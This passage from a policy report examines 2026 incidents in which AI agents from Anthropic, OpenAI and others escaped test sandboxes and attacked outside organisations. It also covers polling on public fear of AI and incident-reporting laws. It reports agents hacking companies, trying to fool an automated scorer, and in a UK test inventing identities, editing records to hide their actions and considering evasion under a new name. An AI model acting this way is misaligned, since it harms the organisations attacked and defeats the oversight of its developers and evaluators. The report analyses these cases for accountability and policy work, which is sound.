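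The July explanation amounted to human error, which belongs in Coombs's strongest category of responsibility, and Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Accepting that responsibility could damage the company, but the explanation also protected Claude's reputation, and a configuration mistake is much easier to fix than a model whose reasoning leads it to attack. Meta, whose own model had a similar accident in an Irregular test, blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to Furze. Coombs calls the strategy of blaming an outside party "scapegoat", whether or not that party deserves the blame.

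Journalists interpreted Anthropic's July account differently. SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure* described an "AI Containment Breach", which was accurate but incomplete. Its headline equated the incidents with OpenAI's, although OpenAI's models had got out by exploiting an unknown flaw and Anthropic's had used a connection that was already open. Forkast accepted that the infrastructure had failed but argued that the behaviour Anthropic described was more complicated than the company's explanation. Anthropic had itself published the details that cast doubt on its conclusion.

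Public accounts kept repeating the first explanation after the evidence no longer supported it. Furze, writing at the end of August or later, quoted the "operational failure" line as more honest than OpenAI's rhetoric and concluded that the systems were "working exactly as designed". OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor dated September 1, attributes the break-ins to misconfigured test environments, although Anthropic had named two alignment issues the day before.

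Furze also argues that talk of "rogue" AI serves technology companies because it implies that only they can protect the public from it. That may be true of some marketing, but it poorly describes what these companies said after their own incidents. Anthropic played down its models' part in July, and OpenAI never used the word "rogue" in its announcement.

### The UK government's test

The UK AI Security Institute's test in late July 2026 bears directly on Anthropic's first explanation, because it involved the same model but no faulty setting. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions in 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in 35. There were none in the other 44 runs.

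In the worst run, the agent invented identities to get malicious code approved. When somebody challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. No harm resulted, because a maintainer refused the code and a member of the public ran it only in a protected environment. Anthropic had found no attempts to conceal evidence in its own four incidents, so the British test exposed a problem that its review had not.

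The institute at first blamed part of the behaviour on its own set-up, including the faulty prompts. It also acknowledged that nobody had specifically told the agent not to use the open internet or manipulate people. A government tester has less reason than a developer to protect a model's reputation, though it has its own to protect.

Later work put more of the responsibility on the model. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person. This did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Anthropic's own October assessment called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", which is a very different explanation from a harness failure.

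### Rating who acted apart from why

Rating who acted separately from why, as Lemieux and Abouzeid do, would have prevented much of this confusion. They allow a "high" rating for a cause only if researchers have run a controlled comparison or an independent party has confirmed the cause.

| Incident | Confidence that an agent did it | Confidence in the explanation | Who supplied the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
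| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | High | Medium, contested | Developer, victim and outside investigators |
| Anthropic's four test incidents | High | Medium, revised | Developer, with an outside review under way |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | High | Medium, a "mixed picture" | Government |
| OpenAI agent that used a leaked access key and invented data | High | Low | Developer |
| Blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected an agent's code | Low | Low | Victim |

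The full list has eight entries that rely only on a developer's report, and six of those are rated "low" for the cause. Those ratings mean that nobody else was in a position to check the developers' explanations, not that the explanations were wrong. The blog post is the only listed incident involving a deployed system outside the companies' own use. It has the weakest evidence on both counts because the agent's operator was anonymous and it is hard to know how much that person told the agent to do.

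A company can also easily mistake who acted. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) cites a technical report from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, about an agent in training that opened a reverse SSH tunnel and mined cryptocurrency without permission. A reverse SSH tunnel is an encrypted connection from inside a protected network to a machine outside it. Criminals who break into servers often do both, so a security team that saw only the network traffic would have good reason to suspect an intruder. To rule one out, the team would have to match the traffic to the agent's recorded actions.

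A company could make the same separation in its public statements. On July 30, Anthropic could have reported with high confidence that Claude broke into three organisations and that the internet connection was a mistake, and left open why Claude carried on. It would still have had the benefit of disclosing first, and would have had less to retract in September.

### Explanations that nobody corrects

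We know about these cases because somebody disclosed them or the chatbot misbehaved in public, which limits what they can show about companies in general. Anthropic's first search missed one of its four incidents, from January 2026, and the company later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that the organisation running an agent also controls the records, the labels and the timing of any announcement.

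The sample probably overrepresents companies that corrected themselves, as Anthropic did and as xAI did in July 2025, because outsiders can compare their two explanations. If a company wrongly blamed a hacker and never looked again, the case would look like an ordinary hijacking. It is therefore impossible to tell from these cases how often companies blame the wrong party, or whether they are more likely to invent an attacker than to overlook a fault in the model.

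A company's interest in an explanation is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't show that the explanation is false. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, which helped investigate OpenAI's agents, examine all four incidents. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the incident period, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, compared with the six days investigators spent at OpenAI.

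## What surveys show about public fears and support for safeguards

In the summer and autumn of 2026, pollsters repeatedly asked Americans how much they worried about AI and what the government should do about it. None of the polls described here included a question about hijacked AI as a separate danger. But they show whether Americans worry more about people using AI to do harm or about AI acting on its own, and whether support for safeguards depends on which of the two they fear. Some also help show whether the break-in at Hugging Face changed anyone's mind.

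### What a question about AI risk measures

Survey questions about AI risk can be about harm that people do with AI or about AI acting against people, and many mix the two. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, has examples of each. Two other September surveys covered similar fears, one for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and one by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Labow (2026) summarises the AP-NORC survey in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

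| Subject of the question | Wording, as the pollster reported it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People using AI to do harm | "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity" (Quinnipiac) | 52% are more concerned about this |
| AI acting against people | "autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity" (Quinnipiac) | 33% are more concerned about this |
| AI acting against people | AI models "will act on their own to harm people" (CBS News) | Most Americans worry about this |
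| Either | Future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (Quinnipiac) | 73% are very or somewhat concerned |
| Either | "keeping AI under human control" (AP-NORC) | About 8 in 10 want the government to prioritise this |

The survival question covers more than one way AI could threaten humanity. One participant may have pictured a terrorist using a chatbot to design a virus, and another a machine that turns on its makers. Both would count towards the 73%, so a headline that describes the figure as fear of rogue AI would go beyond what people were asked.

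Survey questions about safeguards can also focus on one cause of harm. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute (2026), an advocacy group, asked about government tests of new models, which it described as checking "whether the models could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks". This wording describes misuse. People who support such tests have not necessarily considered whether a model might attack a company while trying to pass an exam.

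None of these questions clearly covers hijacking. If a stranger's hidden instruction makes an AI office assistant leak contracts, a human has used AI to do harm, but the assistant's owner did not order the leak, and the AI carried it out itself. People who worry about this could reasonably choose either of Quinnipiac's two options. The attack on an Asia-Pacific government that Dream discovered is hard to classify for the same reason, since somebody set up those agents and they then worked autonomously.

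### More people fear the user than the machine

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival and 35% were somewhat concerned. When pollsters asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, 33% chose autonomous agents, 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity.

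A 19-point gap is too large to be a sampling accident in a poll of Quinnipiac's usual size. It also appeared when autonomous agents were in the news, and Quinnipiac's press release began with the words "Following recent warnings about rogue AI agents". Those words introduced the results to journalists, so they probably didn't affect the answers. But they could easily lead a reporter to connect the 73% with agents rather than with the people who use them.

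The CBS News finding that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people is compatible with the Quinnipiac result. Quinnipiac made people choose the greater of two worries, so even someone very worried about both had to pick one. The 33% is the share of Americans who fear autonomous AI more than they fear human misuse, not the share who fear autonomous AI at all.

People also mention misuse more often when nobody suggests it to them. For *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), the polling company Civiqs asked Americans between April and August 2025 in what ways they thought AI was unsafe. It sorted 4,565 written answers into 11 categories with the help of AI, and its staff reviewed the results.

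| Main reason for calling AI unsafe | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Misinformation and mistakes | 21% |
| Malicious use by bad actors | 14% |
| Lack of control and regulation | 12% |
| Dependence and loss of critical thinking | 11% |
| Jobs and wider social or economic effects | 9% |
| Deepfakes, impersonation and identity fraud | 8% |
| AI becoming autonomous, or a "Terminator scenario" | 8% |
| Privacy and data security | 7% |
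| Bias | 7% |
| Environmental effects | 2% |
| Education and cheating | 1% |

Deepfakes and identity fraud are also mostly the work of people. Counting them with malicious use brings the total to 22%, nearly three times the share who mainly feared autonomous AI. One respondent wrote that "it is humans with bad intentions that are the problem". Another thought that AI was "already trying to eliminate any limits humans put on it". OpenAI's agents did something similar almost a year later.

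These percentages understate how many people hold each fear, because Civiqs counted each answer only under its strongest concern. Someone who mentioned scams at length and the *Terminator* films in passing would count only under malicious use. The question also assumed that AI is unsafe, and Civiqs left out the few people who disagreed or were unsure. Still, Quinnipiac found the same order a year later using very different methods.

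None of the 11 categories covers outsiders taking over somebody else's AI. Some people may have mentioned hijacking, and Civiqs could have filed those answers under malicious use or data security, but they were evidently not common enough to need their own category. Most people know what a scammer is and have heard of Skynet, but prompt injection is hard to imagine without an explanation of how it works.

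### The two meanings of "control"

The word "control" causes a similar problem to "rogue". In Civiqs' results, the answers quoted under "lack of control and regulation" are mostly about companies, although the category's name suggests machines that escape. One person complained that companies "are moving too fast to chase profit with AI". Another asked who was monitoring the experts who write the software.

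About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that "keeping AI under human control" was an extremely or very important task for the US government. Some of them were presumably thinking of a machine escaping. Others may have wanted a person to approve medical or military decisions, or elected officials to have more power over technology companies. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about as many people wanted the government to prioritise protecting the workforce, and that about half said promoting innovation was extremely or very important.

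Pollsters could ask a follow-up question about what people thought control would prevent. Without one, the result shows that the public wants the government to do something about control, but legislators can't tell from it whether to work on training, permissions or the conduct of companies.

### Support for safeguards does not depend on the fear

In the same September poll, Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. The poll also found that 91% thought it very or somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails. While 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, 47% wanted them to slow down.

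These figures make it possible to check whether support comes only from people who fear for human survival. Because 73% were concerned about survival, 27% were not concerned or gave no opinion. Even if every one of the concerned people supported safety standards, the other supporters would have to come from the remaining 27%:

86% − 73% = 13%

So at least 13 of those 27 points, or about half the group, were people who supported the standards. The true share is probably higher, since some of the people concerned about survival must have opposed the standards or had no opinion.

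The same method shows that most people in both groups supported independent standards, the 52% who worried more about human misuse and the 33% who worried more about autonomous agents. Only 14% of people did not support the standards. Even if all of them were in the first group, supporters would still make up 38 of its 52 percentage points, or 73% of the group. If all of them were in the second group, supporters would make up 19 of its 33 points, or 58%.

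This suggests that confusing hijacking with misalignment has little effect on whether people want safeguards, because most want them anyway. The confusion could still affect which safeguards they want, but the phrase "independent safety standards" is too broad to show that. It could mean testing models for bad tendencies, limiting what an assistant can do after it reads a stranger's email, or checking customers' identities, so people can support the standards whichever cause they have in mind.

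Distrust may explain some of this agreement. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People who expect a company to cut corners have a reason to want outside checks, even if they have no particular accident in mind. However, in a September Politico poll described in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), only 26% thought AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt.

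### Looking for an effect of the July incident

OpenAI announced on July 21 that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. Measuring whether the announcement changed opinion would require polls that asked the same question in the same way before and after that date. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, is the most suitable baseline. The center interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 between June 16 and July 19, and 1,241 people took part both times.

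| View | February–March | June–July | Change in the full samples | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 points | −2.1 to +7.2 |
| AI's effect on the country will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 points | −7.2 to +2.4 |
| Opposes new data centres nearby | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 points | +6.9 to +16.6 |

The second round ended two days before OpenAI's announcement. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion on July 16, so a few late participants could have heard about it, but they could not have known whose agents were responsible. The figures therefore show public opinion before people had heard the misalignment explanation. Two thirds of adults already thought the government was doing too little, and opposition to data centres had already risen sharply in four months.

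Interviewing the same people again also lets researchers directly measure how each person's views changed. For the question about regulation, this reduces the uncertainty from about ±4.7 points to about ±3.7. A third round with the same panel would be a good test of the incident's effect if the incident moved opinion by more than about 3.7 points.

Quinnipiac repeated one question on both sides of the incident. In Quinnipiac University Poll's March release, also called *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 55% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In September the figure was 53%. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September margin was similar, the uncertainty in the difference between them is:

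√(3.3² + 3.3²) ≈ 4.7 points

A two-point fall is well within that range. The large rise in Americans' pessimism about AI came before OpenAI's agents attacked anyone. In April 2025, only 44% had expected more harm than good.

This is the best evidence on the incident's effect, and it points to little or none. But the question is about daily life, and a person could be alarmed by the break-in without expecting it to affect their own. An unchanged average can also hide opposite shifts within groups. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a survey in which overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest hardly changed between late 2024 and August 2026, while confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans.

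The news may also have changed its readers' views without visibly shifting national opinion, because many people may not have heard it. Suppose a quarter of adults learned about the break-in, and 12% of them newly wanted more regulation as a result. National support for more regulation would rise by 3 percentage points (0.25 × 12), too small a change to detect reliably even with the Annenberg panel.

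Some evidence suggests that concern about AI rose in September. YouGov regularly polls Americans for *The Economist*. Its *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans surveyed on September 18–21 called the risks of AI very serious. By then, people had heard much more than the July news. Landymore notes that an Anthropic researcher had resigned that month, warning that the company was gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called for a slowdown, with support from Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. A rise in September could reflect any or all of these events.

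### How to find a trend that is not there

Several polls asked whether AI was developing too fast, but they were taken at different times, so comparing their results may not fill the gaps. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the result of a Fox News poll from January. YouGov (2026) asked in May, and YouGov's late-July poll (2026) took place within a week of OpenAI's announcement. AP-NORC followed in September.

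| Poll | Interviews in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% |
| YouGov | May 9–11 | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| YouGov | July 25–27 | 63% | 24% | 2% | 11% |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

Depending on which polls they compared, someone could report that alarm rose by 5 points after the incident (January to September) or fell by 8 (between YouGov's two polls). The second comparison would imply that a break-in by escaped agents had calmed people down.

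The last column explains YouGov's apparent fall. In May the answers add up to 100%, but in July they add up to only 89%. The likeliest reason is that people could choose "not sure" in July and not in May. Leaving out the undecided makes the July figures comparable:

63 / (63 + 24 + 2) ≈ 71%

The same calculation gives 27% for "about right" and 2% for "too slow". All three figures then match May's, so the 8-point fall disappears. This assumes that undecided people would have split the same way as everyone else, but it is a far more plausible explanation for the fall than a sudden loss of concern.

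Pollsters can also get very different results because they offer different answer choices. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) found that 39% of adults said AI does more harm than good, while Quinnipiac found 55% in March. Gallup also let participants say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. Quinnipiac did not report a middle option, and it asked about people's daily lives rather than about AI in general.

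Pollsters also find their participants in different ways. Quinnipiac calls random phone numbers, AP-NORC draws on a panel recruited by random sampling, and YouGov selects from people who have volunteered to take surveys. Each method reaches a slightly different group of people, and weighting the results by traits such as age and education only partly corrects for this. If one pollster's survey before an incident differs from another's after it, the difference may therefore come from their methods rather than the incident.

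Publication dates can also make survey answers look like reactions to the break-in when people gave them before it was public. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reported on August 18 that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. That was four weeks after OpenAI's announcement, but the Pew Research Center (2026) had done the survey on June 22–28. Gallup's finding that the "more harm than good" group had grown from 31% to 39% in a year was in the news by July 29, according to Semafor. Gallup probably did most or all of the interviews before anyone outside OpenAI knew what its agents had done.

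### The incident as a campaign message

Message tests give some idea of how people react when they first hear the story, which the polls can't show. Engagious, a research company, ran dial tests, in which participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to a message. It held two rounds of focus groups, on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises the results.

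In the first round, the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports "a sizable persuasive effect" and says people no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering.

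Three to four weeks after the headlines about a "rogue" model, most of the focus group participants did not know about the incident. Focus groups are too small to represent the country, but this finding fits the lack of change in answers to Quinnipiac's repeated question. Much of the public may have had no explanation of the break-in, mistaken or otherwise.

It is much less clear that the incident caused the change between the rounds. Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It replaced the argument that AI makes people "dumber" with one that AI is dehumanising, which did much better, and added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Because the incident replaced the executives, nobody can tell whether conservatives responded to the story or to the absence of three people they did not find persuasive. Engagious does not describe assigning people to the scripts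 at random, and its summary has no participant numbers or dial scores. A fair test would randomly give some people the new script with the incident and others the same script without it.

Engagious also does not say who paid for the research. The study was evidently meant to find a good argument for regulation, since the summary calls its main result "a compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails". Engagious tested an optimistic script for the other side too, and judged its arguments weak. Readers should know who the sponsor was before relying on the results, although a sponsor with a stake in the outcome would not make them false.

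Participants had supported all six policies in the first round, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The incident made the danger seem real, but it was not needed to win support. This agrees with the Quinnipiac figures, in which many people unconcerned about human survival still wanted safety standards. The incident may have made support stronger or more urgent, which matters in an election campaign, but Engagious did not publish measurements of that.

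The successful script also used one kind of incident to support several kinds of fear. After describing the break-in, it included warnings about humans causing catastrophes with AI, humans using AI to gain control over others, and AI threatening people by itself. The break-in is direct evidence only for the last, because no human told the agents to attack Hugging Face. It has some bearing on the other two because it shows that models have hacking skills a criminal could use. But listeners who had just learned of the incident would have found it hard to tell which fears it directly supported.

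The six policies varied just as much in how they relate to what happened.

| Policy in the script | Connection with the Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Companies must report worrying incidents | Close, since OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in May |
| Companies must have a "kill switch" | Some, though OpenAI first had to notice the attack |
| The Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks | Some, if the tests measure how models behave as well as what they can do |
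| States may pass safety laws if Congress does nothing | Depends on the laws |
| Stronger export controls on AI chips | None, since the agents belonged to an American company |
| More say for citizens over data centres | None |

Engagious' summary of the script describes the model as escaping its "sandbox" (a sealed test environment), hacking others and "engaging in deception". The first two claims are accurate, but according to Greenblatt's account, the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, though they did try hard to fool an automated scorer. Participants compared the story with *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and *I, Robot*, films in which machines turn against people. Engagious suspected that its own references to Hollywood had encouraged these comparisons. A true story about agents trying to pass a test could therefore have led people to imagine a more hostile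 machine than the investigation found.

### Whether one fear crowds out another

Critics often worry that talk about extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. If so, a burst of stories about misaligned agents might make people less concerned about scams, bias or hijacked assistants. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the general idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in *PNAS* in 2025. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

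In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about the immediate harms to begin with. The experiments are stronger evidence than any comparison between polls, because the researchers controlled what people read and registered their plans before collecting the data. The results count against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry and so must worry less about one danger to worry more about another.

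These surveys do not test what happens when a report gives the wrong cause. Hoes and Gilardi compared broad kinds of message about AI, not two explanations of one event. A reader could remain just as worried about fraud while wrongly believing that a hijacked assistant had chosen to leak its owner's files. Asking how worried people are would not reveal this error, because the reader's level of concern would still be right.

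The experiments also don't show that governments and companies can address every danger at once. A person can become more worried about two risks at the same time, but a security team that spends a month retraining a model has a month less to restrict what the model can do with outside email. Newspapers have limited space too, and Bryce and colleagues found that coverage of other risks fell when COVID-19 dominated the news. Stories about misaligned agents could similarly displace coverage of prompt injection, even if readers' concern about it stayed the same.

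To test whether accounts of misalignment make people give less priority to preventing hijacking, a survey would have to make participants choose between safeguards. Researchers could randomly assign people to read an account of a hijacking, an account of misalignment or neither, then ask them to divide a fixed safety budget between retraining models, restricting permissions and catching criminals. If those who read about misalignment gave less to permissions than those who read nothing, misalignment would have displaced hijacking in their spending choices, which matter for policy, even if people were as worried as before.

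## Which risks laws and regulators respond to

Unlike people who tell a pollster they want safety standards for AI, legislators have to decide what the standards should prevent, because a law must define the events that trigger it. The definitions in recent laws and bills show which causes of harm each one covers and whether a company reporting an incident has to explain its cause.

### A bill older than its main example

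On July 23, 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. The bill would require the largest AI companies to be able to suspend a user's access, stop a model from running or shut it down. Those companies would also have to report certain serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of them. After such an incident, the department could order a shutdown or a milder measure, and could fine a company up to $20 million for each day it disobeyed.

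*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), an announcement from Lieu's office, bases the sponsors' case for the bill on two events. In the first, the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol "went rogue". In the second, the Department of Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because their hacking abilities were so advanced. The announcement claims that the bill addresses the problems caused by both.

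The draft on Lieu's website is stamped 1:07 p.m. on July 13, before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 and OpenAI announced its part on July 21. The break-in therefore can't have inspired the text, although it gave the sponsors a vivid example two days before they introduced the bill. The restrictions on Anthropic's models began on June 12, so they could have influenced the drafting.

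Other proposals were under way. In early June, two House members released a draft law on "catastrophic" AI risks, as Grande (2026) reported in *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Moran had a draft of the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) by June 23. A 2025 U.S. Senate bill already defined a "loss-of-control scenario". The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would create federal oversight of the most advanced models, is stamped July 22, but given its length, drafting must have begun earlier. A news story on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office says lawmakers proposed what seems to be the same bill "days after" OpenAI's announcement. The timing is correct, but a reader could easily conclude that the announcement prompted the bill.

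In this case the event mostly publicized plans that legislators had already made, though it may also have improved the plans' chances. In August, Lieu argued on CNBC that Congress should pass the bill that year because AI models were already hacking other companies, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). It isn't possible to tell from the stamps whether the break-in led to an earlier introduction or won the bill any votes. A bill written before an incident may not fit that incident, even if its supporters often mention the two together.

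### Whether the bill would have covered the break-in

The reporting duty and the emergency power both depend on a "covered incident", which must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means provoking or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Tom's Hardware concluded in *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power. If so, OpenAI would not have had to report the attack either.

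A court could instead decide that the red-teaming ended when the agents escaped. The bill's definition of red-teaming covers only structured testing "in a controlled environment". The agents' environment was no longer controlled once they reached the internet, and Hugging Face had never agreed to take part in a test.

The weak point in this argument is the phrase "or other structured testing", which the bill does not define. If red-teaming is structured testing in a controlled environment, then other structured testing presumably includes tests in uncontrolled environments. A company whose test was poorly contained could claim the exemption because it was still running a test. The bill probably would not have required a report of the incident its sponsors cite, though its wording could be disputed.

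Without the exclusion, the incident would probably have qualified.

| Type of covered incident | Whether the break-in fits, ignoring the exclusion for tests |
|---|---|
| Interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down | Apparently not |
| Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage | Apparently not |
| Concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Arguably, because agents tried to alter the records of their own actions |
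| Loss of control, meaning pursuit of a goal that the developer or operator did not intend | Probably |

Even the last row requires some judgment. OpenAI gave its agents the goal of passing the test but did not want them to use the method they used. But their actions fit two of the bill's examples of loss of control: acting against instructions in a high-stakes setting and altering safety restrictions without permission.

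A second obstacle is that the bill applies only to companies that offer an AI system to outside customers and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that had no customers. If officials applied the definition to each model separately, that model would fall outside the law. The Department of Homeland Security could correct this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology every year. The bill gives it no similar power over the definition of a covered incident, so only Congress could remove the exclusion for tests.

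The other event the sponsors cite is no better a match for the bill. The department could issue an emergency order only if it determined that a covered incident "has occurred", and a model's skill at hacking is not such an incident. The sponsors also simplified what happened. According to Tom's Hardware, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the two models, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check customers' nationality in real time. The government was worried about who might use the models, so in their announcement the sponsors support one bill with both a case of misalignment and a fear of misuse.

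There are good reasons to exclude some tests. Developers provoke bad behaviour on purpose. If they had to report every instance, the department would receive many reports about events that harmed nobody, and some companies might test less. Congress could deal with this by excluding only behaviour whose effects stay inside the test environment. OpenAI would then have had to report the break-in, and Anthropic's incidents with real companies would also have lost the exemption.

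### How legal definitions treat the cause

The Kill Switch Act's definition of loss of control does not depend on who set the unintended goal. Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent to manage its substations, and a hidden instruction in an email makes the agent switch one off. Neither the developer nor the operator intended this, so it would count as loss of control. It would also count if the agent switched off the substation as a shortcut to meeting a cost target.

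Combining hijacked and misaligned systems makes sense for an emergency power, because officials may need to stop a system before anyone knows why it is misbehaving. It makes less sense for a report that a company has 15 days to write. The bill requires only "a report regarding such incident" and does not specify its contents. The department could add requirements in its rules, but without them, any count of "loss-of-control scenarios" might mix hijacked systems with misaligned ones.

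California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. The definition includes loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model elsewhere. Either counts only if somebody dies or is injured.

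California's AI law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face because nobody was hurt. KQED adds in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the statute puts that exclusion in a separate item on models that deceive their developers, so the lack of an injury is the simpler explanation. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considered it strong but that more work was needed.

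The FRONTIER Act has almost the same list of critical safety incidents but does not require that anyone be injured. It counts any "loss of control" of an advanced model, and its exclusion for evaluations applies only to deception, so the break-in would fit its definition much more easily. However, the bill's list of definitions does not include "loss of control", which could lead to new disputes.

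In the European Union, the main guide is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary. The code treats "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights as a type of serious cybersecurity breach, a term that covers both a thief stealing a model and a model copying itself out of the company.

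But companies that sign the code also have to investigate the cause. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says a report must include the chain of events and a root cause analysis, which describes the model's outputs and the factors that led to them, including the inputs. If a hidden instruction had hijacked an AI system, the input would be the best evidence of it. The code allows time for this work, with a first deadline of 2 to 15 days depending on severity, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days after the company resolves the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

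Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would also require a company to report what it knows about an incident's cause within seven days, including any known or suspected "threat actor, attack vector, system vulnerability, safeguard failure", or other relevant information. Three of the four named items come from ordinary computer security. A company could easily fill them in after a hijacking, but it would have to put a model's own tendency to break rules under "other", unless it described that tendency as a failed safeguard.

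| | Status | Outsider steals the weights | System escapes human control | Report must give a cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Covered if someone dies or is injured | Covered if someone dies or is injured | No, a short description is enough |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Covered as a cybersecurity breach | Covered if it leads to a serious incident | Yes, with a root cause analysis |
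| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Not listed | Covered outside tests | No |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | Covered | Covered, with a narrow exclusion for tests | Yes, as far as the company knows |

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) puts the policy goal first among seven features that define a reporting system. Differences in goals explain much of the variation in this table. A government needs to hear about a dangerous system quickly if it wants to shut it down, but to prevent the next incident it needs to know the cause, even if the answer takes months.

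Moran's bill would have had the best chance of catching the events at OpenAI early. It excludes behaviour in a test only if the test was designed to produce that behaviour and was its only cause, the model is not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in production. The exclusion would probably not have covered the internet access, because ExploitGym was designed to make models attack test programs, not get onto the internet. An OpenAI team saw cases of forbidden internet access in late May. If the bill had been law and had covered those models, OpenAI might have had to send a report in early June, about a month before the break-in. Nobody can know whether officials would have understood the report's importance.

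The bill would also bar governments and plaintiffs from using a report as evidence against the developer. That should make companies more willing to admit an embarrassing cause, or to revise a first explanation as Anthropic did. But the reports would be exempt from public disclosure, as they would be under the Kill Switch Act, so the public could go on believing that an AI had gone "rogue" after officials learned it had been hijacked.

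### California's suit against OpenAI

Existing laws deal extensively with people who break into computers. KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, to imagine that a foreign state had deliberately attacked Hugging Face in the same way. He replied that this would probably be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and would eventually lead to an indictment or sanctions. Prosecutors generally have to show that a person intended the break-in. They could in principle do this if someone hijacked or misused an AI, but not if a misaligned AI attacked a company against its developer's wishes.

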